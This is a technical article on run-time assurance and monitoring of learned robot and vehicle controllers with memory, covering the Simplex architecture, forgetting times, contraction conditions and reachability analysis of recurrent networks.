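# Run-time assurance and monitoring of learned controllers that have memory

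## Controllers with memory and the idea of run-time assurance

A controller turns a machine's sensor readings into commands for its motors, brakes or valves. A learned controller does this with a neural network, which its designers train on data or in simulation instead of writing the rule themselves. Researchers now use such networks to fly quadrotors, walk legged robots and move robot arms. Many of the newer ones have memory, so their commands depend on earlier readings as well as the present one. Run-time assurance is a way of supervising a controller that nobody has fully verified. A separate mechanism checks the controller while the machine operates, and changes or replaces its commands when they would endanger the system.

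Memory makes that supervision harder to do without and also harder to get right.

### With and without memory

The usual textbook controller has no memory. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write it as a function from the current measurement, and possibly a reference signal such as a target speed, to a command. Leaving out the reference signal gives

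$$u = \pi(y)$$

where $y$ is the sensor reading, $u$ is the command and $\pi$, the policy, is the function that training produced. The same $y$ always gives the same $u$ (or, if the policy draws its commands at random, the same odds over commands).

A controller with memory needs two functions:

$$u_t = \pi(y_t, h_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = g(h_t, y_t)$$

Here $t$ counts control steps, $y_t$ is the reading at step $t$, and $u_t$ is the command. The memory state $h_t$ is everything the controller carries from one step to the next that affects its output. The function $g$ updates the memory state, and a reset returns the memory state to $h_0$. If the network also receives its last command or a reward, $y_t$ includes them.

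Substituting the second equation into itself gives $h_2 = g(g(h_0, y_0), y_1)$. Repeating the substitution shows that $u_t$ can depend on every reading since the last reset. The history is the sequence of inputs and executed commands up to the present step. The memory state is what the controller retains of that history, and two different histories can produce the same memory state.

Designers add memory to handle partial observation, in which the sensors do not reveal the full physical state. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Training as Residual Memory for Robot Policies* that similar observations can follow from different histories and call for different actions. In one test task from *Gated Memory Policy* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, a robot takes a cube out of one of four bins, holds it in the air for two seconds, and has to put it back in the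 same bin, so it must remember which bin the cube came from.

Memory can make a controller perform worse, even apart from safety. Gao and colleagues found that, on tasks where the current observation suffices, a policy given 120 steps of history did significantly worse than the same kind of policy with 16 steps or none.

### Where the memory sits

The review *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) groups the ways a deployed robot can store recent experience into three kinds: a single vector, temporary weights and a context window. A slightly finer division is useful for supervision, because kinds of memory differ in how long an old reading can keep affecting the controller and in what an engineer must clear to reset them.

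The simplest memory is a fixed window of past inputs. Then $h_t$ is a list of the last few readings, and $g$ appends the newest and drops the oldest. The policy of Gao and colleagues has a sliding window over earlier stretches of movement, with one compressed camera image and the commands issued for each stretch. Readings that have dropped out of this window can still influence the policy, because they helped to produce the past commands that remain in it. The policy also has a learned on/off gate that determines at each step, from the present image and the robot's joint readings, whether the history enters the computation. On most steps of an easy task the gate stays off, so a tester who watched only those steps would conclude that the policy has no memory.

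A recurrent network instead keeps a vector of activations and computes the next vector from the last one and the new reading. Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025), in *RAPTOR*, fly quadrotors with a recurrent network of only 2,084 parameters and a hidden layer 16 numbers wide. The architecture sets no limit on how long an old reading can continue to have an effect. The training sequences were 500 steps long, or five seconds of flight, but in use the policy repeatedly flew for several minutes, until the battery was empty. The researchers noticed no limit and believe that the policy works for flights of any length. The many good flights make that belief reasonable but do not prove it.

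An attention context stores past steps in processed form, and the network weighs them again each time it computes a command. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) controls legged and wheeled robots this way. Its network processes time in segments, and each layer can use information from the previous segment. With 6 layers and segments of 128 steps, the network can reach back at most 896 steps, or about 18 seconds at 50 commands per second. On the robot, the cache in that configuration holds at most 255 steps, one fewer than two full segments. But the upper layers' cached entries also carry information from earlier steps, so deleting an old reading does not remove its effect.

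An external store is a bank of records that the policy can look up. In the form Wang and colleagues describe, the bank holds up to a fixed number of records, each a piece of visual information tagged with its time and place. Because a selection rule determines which records stay, a record's age is a poor guide to its influence. A record from the start of a job may remain when one from a few seconds ago is gone.

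The last kind is the least like memory in the everyday sense, because the store is part of the network's own weights. Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues (2026), in *RoboTTT*, divide the parameters of a robot policy into slow weights, which stay as training left them, and fast weights $W$, which change at every control step:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta \, \nabla_W \lVert f_{W_{t-1}}(K_t) - V_t \rVert^2$$

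$f_W$ is a small network inside the large one, $K_t$ and $V_t$ are two learned projections of the current input, and $\eta$ is a step size. The update nudges the small network towards returning $V_t$ when it receives $K_t$. To read the memory out, the policy feeds in another projection, $Q_t$, and uses $f_{W_t}(Q_t)$. The store has the same size however long the task lasts, and Jiang and colleagues pretrained it on contexts of up to 8,000 steps. Each run begins again from a learned starting value $W_0$. (The update comes before the readout, so the present reading passes through the memory on its way to the command. In the notation above, $\pi$ contains that update.)

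Real systems mix these. Wang and colleagues add fast weights to a record bank so that each holds what the other lacks. The memory state then includes both, so clearing only the bank would leave the reset incomplete.

### Frozen weights, changing behaviour

Fixing the weights of a controller with memory fixes only $\pi$ and $g$. The controller's behaviour also depends on $h_t$, which can hold a lot of information, including the results of learning. A checksum of the weights does not capture $h_t$, and testing the controller once may not cover the behaviour that later values of $h_t$ produce.

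Two groups demonstrated this in November 2016 with bandit problems, in which a player faces a row of slot machines ("arms") with unknown payout rates and must find the good ones while playing. In *RL$^2$*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network on many randomly drawn bandits. The network received its last action and reward as inputs, and its activations carried over between plays of the same bandit but were cleared before the next bandit. On new bandits with 10 arms and 100 plays, the trained network collected an average reward of 83.5. Random play averaged 49.9, and an approximation of the Gittins index, a method proven optimal for a closely related problem, averaged 82.8. With 50 arms and 500 plays, the network averaged 438.9, less than the Gittins approximation's 463.7.

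In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network on two-armed bandits for 20,000 episodes of 100 plays, then fixed its weights by setting the learning rate to zero and ran 300 more episodes. Within each new episode, the network still adapted its play to the better arm. It lost less reward than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard hand-designed algorithms, but more than the Gittins index. When the researchers removed the reward signal from its inputs, it performed at chance. The network was therefore learning through its inputs and activations, without any change to its weights. The performance curves average the best five of 100 training configurations, so they are evidence that such networks can exist, but much weaker evidence of how often training produces one. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review,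 describes the result as learning at two speeds, in which training changes the weights slowly across many episodes and the hidden state adapts quickly within each one.

The quadrotor policy of Eschmann and colleagues also adapts with frozen weights, but on a machine that can crash. The same weights controlled ten real quadrotors, from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms, with different motors, frames and propellers. When someone rested a tool on top of a hovering quadrotor, the policy adjusted to the extra weight with no lasting loss of height. A linear formula applied to the policy's 16 hidden numbers recovered the thrust-to-weight ratio of simulated quadrotors with an $R^2$ of 0.949 (1 would be perfect), although the network was not explicitly trained to represent that ratio.

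In the same experiments, the policy produced slow vertical oscillations on some of the quadrotors. Eschmann and colleagues suspect communication delays, since the policy seems to infer the vehicle's properties from changes in velocity. They reproduced the oscillations in simulation by delaying the velocity signal by 10 to 30 milliseconds. If they are right, the weights were sound and the inputs were only slightly late, but the policy's memory held a wrong estimate of the vehicle's properties.

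Adaptation can also continue after a failure: the robots of Liu and colleagues keep their context after a fall and use it in the next attempt. On a two-legged robot without ankle joints, five seconds of prior experience in simulation raised the average progress towards a goal from 0.87 to 0.96 on a scale of 0 to 1. The retained context helps the robot walk, but it also puts the robot in a condition that tests of a freshly reset robot do not include.

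### A vehicle and a wall

A small invented example is enough to show most of what makes supervision difficult. A vehicle drives straight towards a wall. It can brake at 5 m/s² and accelerate at 2 m/s², and its controller issues one command every 0.1 seconds, which holds until the next. With $d_t$ for the distance to the wall in metres, $v_t$ for the speed in metres per second and $u_t$ for the commanded acceleration, anywhere from −5 to 2,

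$$d_{t+1} = d_t - 0.1\,v_t - 0.005\,u_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + 0.1\,u_t$$

as long as the vehicle is still moving forward. The safety rule is that $d$ must stay above zero. The only sensor is a range finder, which measures $d$ and not $v$.

Now let the range finder read 20.0 m, after two different pasts in which the vehicle held a steady speed over the last step:

| Reading 0.1 s ago | Reading now | Speed | Distance needed to stop | Reasonable command |
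|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.5 m | 20.0 m | 5 m/s | 2.5 m | accelerate at 2 m/s² |
| 21.4 m | 20.0 m | 14 m/s | 19.6 m | brake at 5 m/s² |

A controller that stores one earlier reading can tell these cases apart. A memoryless one must give the same command at 20.0 m in both. If it brakes fully until the vehicle stops, the slow vehicle comes to rest 17.5 m short of the wall, and if it accelerates, the fast one hits the wall. The calculation of which commands are safe at each distance and speed comes with the limits on commands. With a real range finder that rounds to 0.1 m, a speed estimate from two readings would be uncertain by up to 1 m/s, which is a reason to store more than one earlier reading.

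A speedometer would fix this particular case, but the commands could still depend on history. Suppose the vehicle has a recurrent controller that infers the strength of the brakes from earlier stops, much as the quadrotor policy infers thrust. Two vehicles at the same distance and speed could then receive different commands because one of them had braked on ice an hour earlier.

### From test points to test sequences

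Suppose the range finder can distinguish only ten readings. If the controller is deterministic and has no memory, ten tests, one for each reading, reveal every command it will ever issue. They do not show whether the vehicle will stay off the wall, because that also depends on its speed.

A test case for a controller with memory has to be a sequence of readings. There are 10 possible sequences of one reading, 100 of two, and $10^{20}$ of twenty. Twenty readings cover two seconds of driving. A simulator that ran a million sequences per second would need about three million years to run every sequence of that length.

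This count is too pessimistic in two respects. Most of the sequences cannot occur, because a vehicle 20 m from a wall cannot be 3 m from it a tenth of a second later. Many sequences may also leave the controller in the same memory state. If only the present reading and the two before it affect the command, then 1,000 cases cover everything, however long the drive. But it may not be possible to establish such a limit for a given network, even a small one. The quadrotor policy's memory holds only sixteen 32-bit numbers, yet these allow $2^{512}$ combinations, or about $10^{154}$. Counting memory states instead of sequences therefore doesn't help until someone has shown which states can arise.

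### The run-time assurance loop

Run-time assurance avoids the count by checking each command as the controller issues it. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* as splitting the control system into two parts, one responsible for performance and the other for safety. In the version with a switch, each control step goes as follows.

1. The primary controller, which is the learned one, proposes a command $u_{\text{des}}$.
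2. The backup controller, which is simpler and which engineers have verified, computes a command $u_{\text{b}}$ of its own. For the vehicle this could be full braking.
3. The monitor decides whether the proposed command is acceptable, given the state of the system.
4. The switch sends $u_{\text{des}}$ to the actuators if the monitor accepts it, and $u_{\text{b}}$ if not. Whichever command goes out becomes part of the history.

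This is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute to try out new control software on a running system without having to trust it. Hobbs and colleagues list its parts as the plant (the machine under control), the primary controller, the backup controller, a boundary monitor that checks for impending violations, and decision logic that switches between the controllers. A second family of designs, safety filters, has no switch and changes an unsafe command as little as necessary.

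The names of the components vary a good deal. *SOTER on ROS* (2020), which implements Simplex for mobile robots, uses the terms "advanced controller", "safe controller" and "decision module". In one simulated case, a drone visits points in a walled square using a motion planner that has no information about the walls. The decision module checks the upcoming planned points and, if one is too close to a wall, switches to the safe controller, which brings the drone back to the middle. The decision module also determines when the advanced controller may take over again.

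The primary controller can be a human pilot. Hobbs and colleagues open with the example of an F-16 whose student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity in May 2016. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS), which didn't require anyone to verify the pilot, then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

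That independence makes the idea attractive for controllers with memory. As Hobbs and colleagues argue, checking the safety mechanism gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat the check when they change the primary controller. A controller that adapts in use changes, in effect, at every step. If the monitor looks only at the proposed command and the physical state, its decision does not depend on which of $10^{20}$ possible histories led to the command.

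However, this argument depends on the monitor knowing the physical state. In the basic scheme, the safety mechanism receives the full state, and the guarantee holds only as far as the model of the machine is correct. If the vehicle's monitor receives only a reading of 20.0 m, it is as badly off as the memoryless controller was. It needs the speed too, from either another sensor or a memory of its own. The monitor must also act before the rule is broken. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer avoid the crash. They also do not present run-time assurance as a replacement for having some confidence in the primary controller.

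This means we have to bound the controller, so that the commands reaching the machine keep it safe whatever the controller's memory contains, and validate the monitor, since the case for safety now rests on it. A monitor can fail by not acting before a violation (a missed hazard) or by acting unnecessarily (a false alarm). False alarms can also do harm. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

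## Finding out how long the controller remembers and what memory states it can reach

A range finder with ten possible values can produce more sequences of twenty readings than anyone could test. Far fewer need testing if readings stop affecting the controller's output once they are old enough. The forgetting time is the number of steps after which differences between past readings no longer change the output by more than a stated amount. Knowing which memory states the controller can reach also helps, because a monitor can then check, while the machine runs, that the controller is in one of them. An engineer can estimate the forgetting time and the reachable states from recorded runs, and for some networks can prove bounds on them.

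### Measuring the forgetting time

The measurement needs only a copy of the controller that runs offline on recorded readings.

1. List everything that persists from one control step to the next. Activations, input buffers, attention caches, record banks and fast weights are the obvious items. Less obvious ones sit around the network: the last command, running averages that scale the inputs, a smoothing filter on the output, timers, the state of a random-number generator.
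2. Check the list, then record what is on it. Save every item, run the controller for a few hundred steps, restore the saved values and feed in the same readings again. On deterministic hardware the commands should match to the last bit, and if they don't, something is missing from the list. Recording can be cheap. The sixteen 32-bit numbers in the quadrotor policy of Eschmann and colleagues come to 64 bytes a step.
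3. Run two copies of the controller on two different histories, then give both the same continuation. If the controller receives its own last command as an input, each copy should receive its own.
4. At each step of the continuation, compute the gap between the two commands, $\lVert u_k - u'_k \rVert$. The forgetting time for this pair is the step from which the gap stays within the tolerance.

The controller's forgetting time is the largest value over all pairs of histories and all continuations. Tests cover only some of these, so the longest forgetting time they measure is a lower bound.

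A difference in memory can also go for some time without affecting the commands. Suppose that one copy of the vehicle controller that infers brake strength has just braked on ice and the other on a dry road. Both may issue the same commands through ten minutes of steady cruising, then differ at the next stop. The continuation therefore has to include situations in which the stored information affects the commands. It also helps to compare the memory states as well as the commands, because once two copies of a deterministic controller have identical memory states, the same readings will always produce the same commands, and the test can stop. If only the commands agree, the memory states may still differ in a way that affects later commands.

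People who train recurrent networks already use a rough forgetting time, called the washout period. Bonassi, Farina and colleagues (2021), in *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control*, trained networks to imitate a simulated chemical plant. This kind of training starts each sequence from a random memory state, so they excluded the first 100 steps (10 seconds) of each 1,000-step sequence from the error calculation.

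All of this concerns the controller alone. On a real machine, different commands produce different motion, so the sensor readings soon differ too. For example, two vehicles that braked at different moments will be at different distances from the wall, no matter how short the controller's memory is.

### Fading memory and contraction

A controller has fading memory if the effect of old inputs dies away. Contraction is the simplest condition that guarantees this. Suppose that, whatever the reading $y$, one update brings any two memory states closer together by at least a fixed factor $\lambda$ below 1:

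$$\lVert g(h, y) - g(h', y) \rVert \le \lambda \lVert h - h' \rVert$$

Two copies that receive the same readings for $k$ steps then satisfy

$$\lVert h_k - h'_k \rVert \le \lambda^k \lVert h_0 - h'_0 \rVert$$

For an initial gap of 10 and a tolerance of 0.01, $\lambda^k$ has to fall to 0.001, so $k$ must be at least $\ln 1000 / \ln(1/\lambda)$.

| $\lambda$ | Steps needed | Time at 50 commands per second |
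|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 66 | 1.3 s |
| 0.99 | 688 | 14 s |
| 0.999 | 6,905 | 138 s |

The rate affects the number of steps far more than the starting gap does. Doubling the gap to 20 adds only 7 steps at $\lambda = 0.9$ and 69 at $\lambda = 0.99$.

These figures are for the memory state, but the forgetting time is measured on the command. If a change of 1 in the memory state can change the command by up to 5, the memory gap has to shrink to 0.002 before the commands agree to within 0.01. That takes 81 steps at $\lambda = 0.9$ and 848 at $\lambda = 0.99$.

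Two real runs never receive exactly the same readings, either. Incremental input-to-state stability allows for this. In the notation used here, the definition that Bonassi and colleagues give is

$$\lVert h_k - h'_k \rVert \le \beta\big(\lVert h_0 - h'_0 \rVert,\, k\big) + \gamma\big(\max_{j} \lVert y_j - y'_j \rVert\big)$$

for every pair of starting states and every pair of input sequences. The function $\beta$ shrinks to zero as $k$ grows, so the starting states stop mattering. The function $\gamma$ is zero when the inputs are equal and grows with the largest difference between them. Plain input-to-state stability is weaker: it keeps the memory state bounded when the inputs are bounded, but two histories can still leave the controller in different places.

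With contraction, $\beta$ is $\lambda^k$ times the initial gap, and $\gamma = b\delta/(1-\lambda)$ if a change of $\delta$ in a reading moves the next memory state by at most $b\delta$. This $\gamma$ sums the effects of all past differences. For $b = 1$ and a constant sensor error of 0.01, the memory state can be off by 0.1 at $\lambda = 0.9$ and by 1 at $\lambda = 0.99$, so a controller that forgets slowly may also let small, persistent sensor errors build up. An engineer can compute $\gamma$ from the network's weights, but Bonassi and colleagues note that a large set of simulated runs gives a less pessimistic estimate, provided the network is known to have the property.

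### Where the past does not fade

A network with a single number for its memory is enough to show how forgetting fails:

$$h_{t+1} = \tanh(a\,h_t + y_t)$$

The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so at $a = 0.9$ this network contracts with $\lambda = 0.9$. At $a = 2$ it is a latch. With zero input it can rest at either 0.96 or −0.96, and it stays on the side of zero where its past left it.

If one copy of the network starts at each resting value and both receive a constant reading of 0.5, the gap between them settles at about 1.8. With a constant reading of 0.6, the lower resting value no longer exists, so the lower copy moves up toward the other and the gap shrinks to 0.01 within fifteen steps. A tester who used only the 0.6 reading would report a forgetting time of fifteen steps, even though the network can hold a value indefinitely at 0.5.

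Tasks often require a latch. For example, a robot that has to return a cube to the bin it came from needs a stored value that doesn't fade while the robot waits.

The attention network of Liu and colleagues has a fixed context window and can reach back at most 896 steps, but a reading may keep its full effect until it passes out of reach. A 500-step trial could therefore show no fading, even though the effect ends later. An external store has no such limit unless its selection rule forces old records out, so a useful continuation fills the store with new records.

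Fast weights forget selectively. Suppose the small inner network in the policy of Jiang and colleagues were just a matrix $W$, so that $f_W(K) = WK$. Take two copies with different matrices, give them the same inputs, and subtract one update from the other. The difference $D = W - W'$ then follows

$$D_t = D_{t-1}\,(I - 2\eta\, K_t K_t^{\top})$$

Each update shrinks the difference only along the direction of the current input projection $K_t$ (for a suitably small step size $\eta$), so what the robot learned about situations that don't recur stays in the weights however many steps pass. This is only a sketch, because the real inner network is non-linear and sits among other layers. But it suggests that the number of steps is the wrong measure for such a memory, because the difference shrinks only if the continuation revisits the same kinds of input.

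If the slow weights also change in use, $\pi$ and $g$ are no longer fixed functions, so a value of $\lambda$ established for last week's weights does not carry over to today's.

### Building the forgetting in

Designers can choose the weights so that a network must forget. Bonassi and colleagues collect conditions of this kind for four families of recurrent network, including the two most common, the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU). Both have gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much of the old memory to keep. In a GRU,

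$$h_{t+1} = z_t \circ h_t + (1 - z_t) \circ \tanh\big(W_r y_t + U_r (f_t \circ h_t) + b_r\big)$$

where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. The network computes the gates $z_t$ and $f_t$ from the present reading and the memory state. When $z_t$ is close to 1, the old memory passes through almost unchanged. The GRU is incrementally stable if

$$\lVert U_r \rVert \Big(\tfrac14 \lVert U_f \rVert + \bar f\Big) + \tfrac14\, \frac{1 + \bar r}{1 - \bar z}\, \lVert U_z \rVert < 1$$

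Here $U_f$ and $U_z$ are the weights the two gates apply to the memory, and each norm is the largest row sum of absolute weights. The upper limits on the gates are $\bar f$ and $\bar z$, and the upper limit on the tanh term is $\bar r$. The condition assumes that readings are scaled to between −1 and 1.

With $\lVert U_r \rVert = 0.5$, $\lVert U_f \rVert = 0.4$, $\bar f = 0.8$ and $\bar r = 0.9$, the first term is 0.45, which leaves 0.55 for the second. If the gate $z$ can reach 0.9, $\lVert U_z \rVert$ must stay below about 0.116. If it can reach 0.99, the limit falls to about 0.012. The condition therefore lets a gate that can hold a value for a long time depend only very weakly on what the memory contains, which rules out latches.

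To apply the condition, Bonassi and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective that rises steeply when the weights violate the inequality, and they accept the network only once the inequality holds. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so it also excludes some networks that do forget. *Contracting Neural Networks* (2026) addresses this problem for simpler recurrent networks by deriving sharper conditions in continuous and discrete time and an explicit formula for the weight matrices that satisfy them.

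Recurrent equilibrium networks need neither a penalty nor a check afterwards. Their structure is a linear system joined to a layer of fixed non-linear functions:

$$h_{t+1} = A h_t + B_1 w_t + B_2 y_t, \qquad w_t = \sigma(C_1 h_t + D_{11} w_t + D_{12} y_t)$$

Since $w_t$ appears on both sides of the second equation, the controller has to solve for it at every step. In the tutorial *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021), the condition for contraction is that a matrix built from the weights is positive definite (all its eigenvalues are above zero). The same condition guarantees that the equation for $w_t$ has a solution. In *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021) compute weights that satisfy this condition from a list of numbers that can take any values. A matrix of the form $X^\top X + \epsilon I$ is positive definite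 for any $X$ and any positive $\epsilon$, so ordinary training can adjust $X$ without restriction, and every network produced during training is contracting. The designer can also limit how strongly the output reacts to the input. *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025) applies the architecture to fast flight and uses such limits to keep the loop stable when the model of the aircraft is wrong.

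These methods make the controller forget, but they don't settle what happens once it is connected to a machine. Gu, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems*, dealt with the whole loop. They describe each activation function by an inequality: tanh, for instance, always lies between the horizontal axis and the line of slope 1. Parts of the machine that nobody has modelled exactly get a similar description, an integral quadratic constraint, which limits a weighted sum over time of their inputs and outputs. If a certain matrix inequality then has a solution, the physical state $x$ obeys

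$$\lVert x_k \rVert \le \sqrt{\mathrm{cond}(P)}\; \rho^k \lVert x_0 \rVert$$

where $\rho$ is the chosen rate, $P$ comes out of the solution, and $\mathrm{cond}(P)$ is the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. The square root can matter in practice. With $\mathrm{cond}(P) = 100$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the bound permits the state to grow tenfold at first, and takes 22 steps to come back below the starting size.

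Training alternates between two steps. An ordinary policy-gradient step changes the weights to increase reward, and a projection then moves them to the nearest weights that satisfy the inequality. The projection is an optimisation whose number of variables grows with the square of the network's size, and solving time usually grows with the cube of the number of variables. Doubling the network's size therefore multiplies the solving time by about 64, but the projection is needed only during training.

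The theorem guarantees convergence to a single resting point when the memory starts at zero. The guarantee is not incremental, so it does not bound how far apart two histories can leave the controller if a changing target or a gust keeps disturbing the loop.

### What the forgetting costs

The guarantee did not reduce reward on the six simulated tasks of Gu and colleagues, which ranged from an inverted pendulum to frequency control in a 39-bus power network. The constrained controllers achieved higher reward than those trained with plain policy gradient, after fewer training steps, and brought every task under control. The unconstrained controllers failed to settle from some starting conditions on every task except vehicle steering, where the vehicle is stable without any control. But the constrained method was also given a partial model of each machine and a starting point from classical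 control design, which plain policy gradient lacked, and this extra knowledge presumably explains some of the advantage. Each result also comes from only three training runs.

A controller that forgets suits tasks like these, in which it should bring a machine to rest. Bonassi and colleagues warn that imposing stability on a network may produce a poor model if the system it has to imitate is unsuitable, such as one with an unstable resting point, so they recommend checking the recorded behaviour first. The equivalent check for a controller is how long it must retain information to do its task. Suppose the cube-sorting robot runs at 50 steps per second and its memory contracts at $\lambda = 0.9$ per step. After the two-second wait, a difference of 10 between "left bin" and "right bin" has shrunk to less than 0.0003. At $\lambda = 0.99$ the difference is still 3.7, which the robot can use,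 but old sensor errors persist for just as long.

A designer could instead store the fact that the controller must remember, such as a bin number, in a separate, explicit variable and let the network forget everything else. The monitor can read that variable directly.

### Computing the memory states that can occur

Contraction limits how far apart two memory states can remain, but it doesn't show where they are. Reachability analysis takes a set of initial states and a range of possible readings, then computes a set that contains every memory state that can follow.

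The most direct method is unrolling, which replaces a recurrent network that runs for $T$ steps with a memoryless network made of $T$ copies, so that an existing verifier can analyze it. For one five-second training sequence of the quadrotor policy, the unrolled network has 500 copies of 2,084 parameters, or about a million parameters in total. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, say unrolling scales poorly because of this growth.

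An invariant avoids this growth. It is a set of memory states that the controller cannot leave while its readings stay within the permitted range. If $h$ is in the set, so is $g(h, y)$ for every permitted reading $y$. For the latch with $a = 2$ and readings between −0.5 and 0.5, the interval from 0.80 to 0.99 is an invariant. From a state in this interval, the lowest possible next value is $\tanh(1.60 - 0.5) = 0.8005$ and the highest is $\tanh(1.98 + 0.5) = 0.986$, and both are in the interval. These two evaluations of tanh are enough to show that the memory stays in the interval at every future step.

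Finding an invariant for a larger network is the hard part, and Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) automated the search in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*. Once they have an invariant, they can treat the memory as an ordinary input that takes any value the invariant allows, so they no longer need to follow the loop. Their prototype ran orders of magnitude faster than the best earlier method. However, the invariant may include states that never occur. If one of these leads to a bad command, the result doesn't show whether the controller is unsafe or the invariant is too loose. Zhang and Xu describe such inconclusive answers as the method's main weakness.

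Other methods push a whole set of states through the network one step at a time. The shape of the set has to be one that a computer can store and transform exactly. A star set, as *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) defines it, has a centre $c$, basis vectors $v_1, \dots, v_m$ and a condition $P$ on their coefficients:

$$\{\, c + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_m v_m \;:\; P(\alpha) \text{ holds} \,\}$$

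Multiplying a star by a weight matrix changes only its centre and basis vectors, so the linear part of a network is easy to handle. The non-linear functions require either adding conditions or splitting the star into several. The audio classifiers in that work have LSTM memory, but their outputs do not affect their later inputs, whereas a controller's do, through the machine it controls.

Zhang and Xu close that loop for networks that use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If a unit's input is certain to be positive or certain to be negative, the function is linear and easy to handle. If the input could have either sign, the set bends, and both cases must be stored. A hybrid zonotope stores them using a variable that can only be −1 or 1, so a single description can hold up to $2^N$ pieces for $N$ uncertain units.

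To keep that number down, the user limits the number of two-valued variables. The algorithm ranks the uncertain units by $-\alpha\beta/2$, the area of the triangle that encloses the bent line, where $\alpha < 0 < \beta$ are the lower and upper bounds on the unit's input. It describes the units with the largest triangles exactly and uses the triangle in place of the bent line for the rest, so the computed set contains the true one but is larger. If this enlarged set stays clear of the unsafe region at every step, the system is safe over that horizon. The method also runs backwards from an unsafe region to the starting states that lead there, which gives a tester concrete sequences to try.

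The main example is a small system of two carts joined by springs and dampers, with four state variables. A recurrent network with 4 memory units stands in for the carts, and another with 8 stands in for the controller. The sets cover five time points 0.1 seconds apart. The number of uncertain units rises from 3 at the second time point to 9 at the fifth, so there can be up to 512 pieces. Zhang and Xu name the desktop computer they used but give no run times, so the example doesn't show how quickly computing time grows with the size of the network or the length of the horizon. They list computational efficiency as future work. At the quadrotor's rate of 100 steps per second, five steps would cover 0.05 seconds.

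### Two assumptions behind the computed sets

Zhang and Xu assume that all memory starts at zero. That is true after a reset, but not for a legged robot that keeps its context after a fall, or for any controller that an engineer wants to analyse mid-task. They say the method extends easily to other starting values. The algebra may well be easy, but someone still has to supply the set of starting values, which the analysis was meant to find.

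Contraction partly solves this problem. If no memory state is larger than $R$, then replacing the memory from $T$ steps ago with zero and replaying the same $T$ readings gives a state that differs from the true one by at most $\lambda^T R$. An engineer can therefore compute the set reachable from zero in $T$ steps, for all permitted readings, and enlarge it by $\lambda^T R$ in every direction. The enlarged set contains the memory state at every moment from step $T$ onwards. The horizon $T$ has to be comparable to the forgetting time for this set to be useful. With $\lambda = 0.9$, five steps leave a margin of $0.59R$, which is little better than the original bound of $R$, and reducing the margin to $0.01R$ takes 44 steps.

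Zhang and Xu also replace the machine with a recurrent network that they trained on simulated data. Their sets are exact for that network, but the calculation does not allow for the difference between the network and the carts. As written, the network receives the command and its own memory, but not the present physical state. If its memory starts at zero, the carts' initial positions and speeds can affect the first prediction only through the controller's command, whereas a real cart moving at speed keeps moving whatever the controller does. The implementation may handle this differently, and Zhang and Xu say that the approach extends to other plant models. For a safety argument, an engineer would want a physical model with a stated error bound instead of the network.

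When the network is too large for any of these methods, sampling gives a weaker answer. Bonassi and colleagues describe the scenario approach, which runs the network from $S$ random starting states with random inputs and takes the smallest set of a chosen shape that contains all the outputs. If

$$S \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + 1\Big)$$

then, with confidence $1 - \beta$, a new random run leaves the set with probability below $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\beta = 10^{-6}$ this takes 2,964 runs, regardless of the size of the network. The same procedure would work for memory states. The result holds only for runs drawn from the same distribution, so it offers no protection against an attacker or an unforeseen kind of weather. The network and the machine must also be stable in the input-to-state sense, or there may be no bounded set to find.

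### Reducing the memory to a finite machine

A finite-state machine has a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them, and standard model checkers can examine every state. If a recurrent policy behaves like a small machine of this kind, a model checker can examine that machine's states instead of the enormous number of bit patterns in the policy's memory.

*On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) points out that every extraction method divides the continuous memory space into regions, explicitly or implicitly, and treats each region as one state of the machine. One well-known method, from *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018), trains small "quantized bottleneck" networks that compress the memory vector and the observation into a few discrete levels. The extractor runs the policy, records which memory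 codes appear and which code follows which, and merges codes that behave alike. Sixteen memory numbers with three levels each allow about 43 million codes, but only those that appear during the runs become states. The method was for policies that choose from a list of actions. *A2* (2019) extracts switching patterns from a recurrent controller that works against strong disturbances.

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found, in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, that the usual reduction to the smallest equivalent machine merges states with different meanings. They instead simplified the unreduced machine in ways that keep the policy's decision points. In seven Atari games and three control benchmarks, they found behaviour that earlier analyses had missed. The merging matters for a monitor because two states that lead to the same action now may need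 different checks.

More recent work aims directly at verification. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extracts finite-state controllers from recurrent policies for partially observed problems, either with the existing automata-learning algorithm Alergia or by training the network with a discrete encoding of its hidden state. Both methods are meant to produce a controller whose decisions match the network's as closely as possible on sampled training runs.

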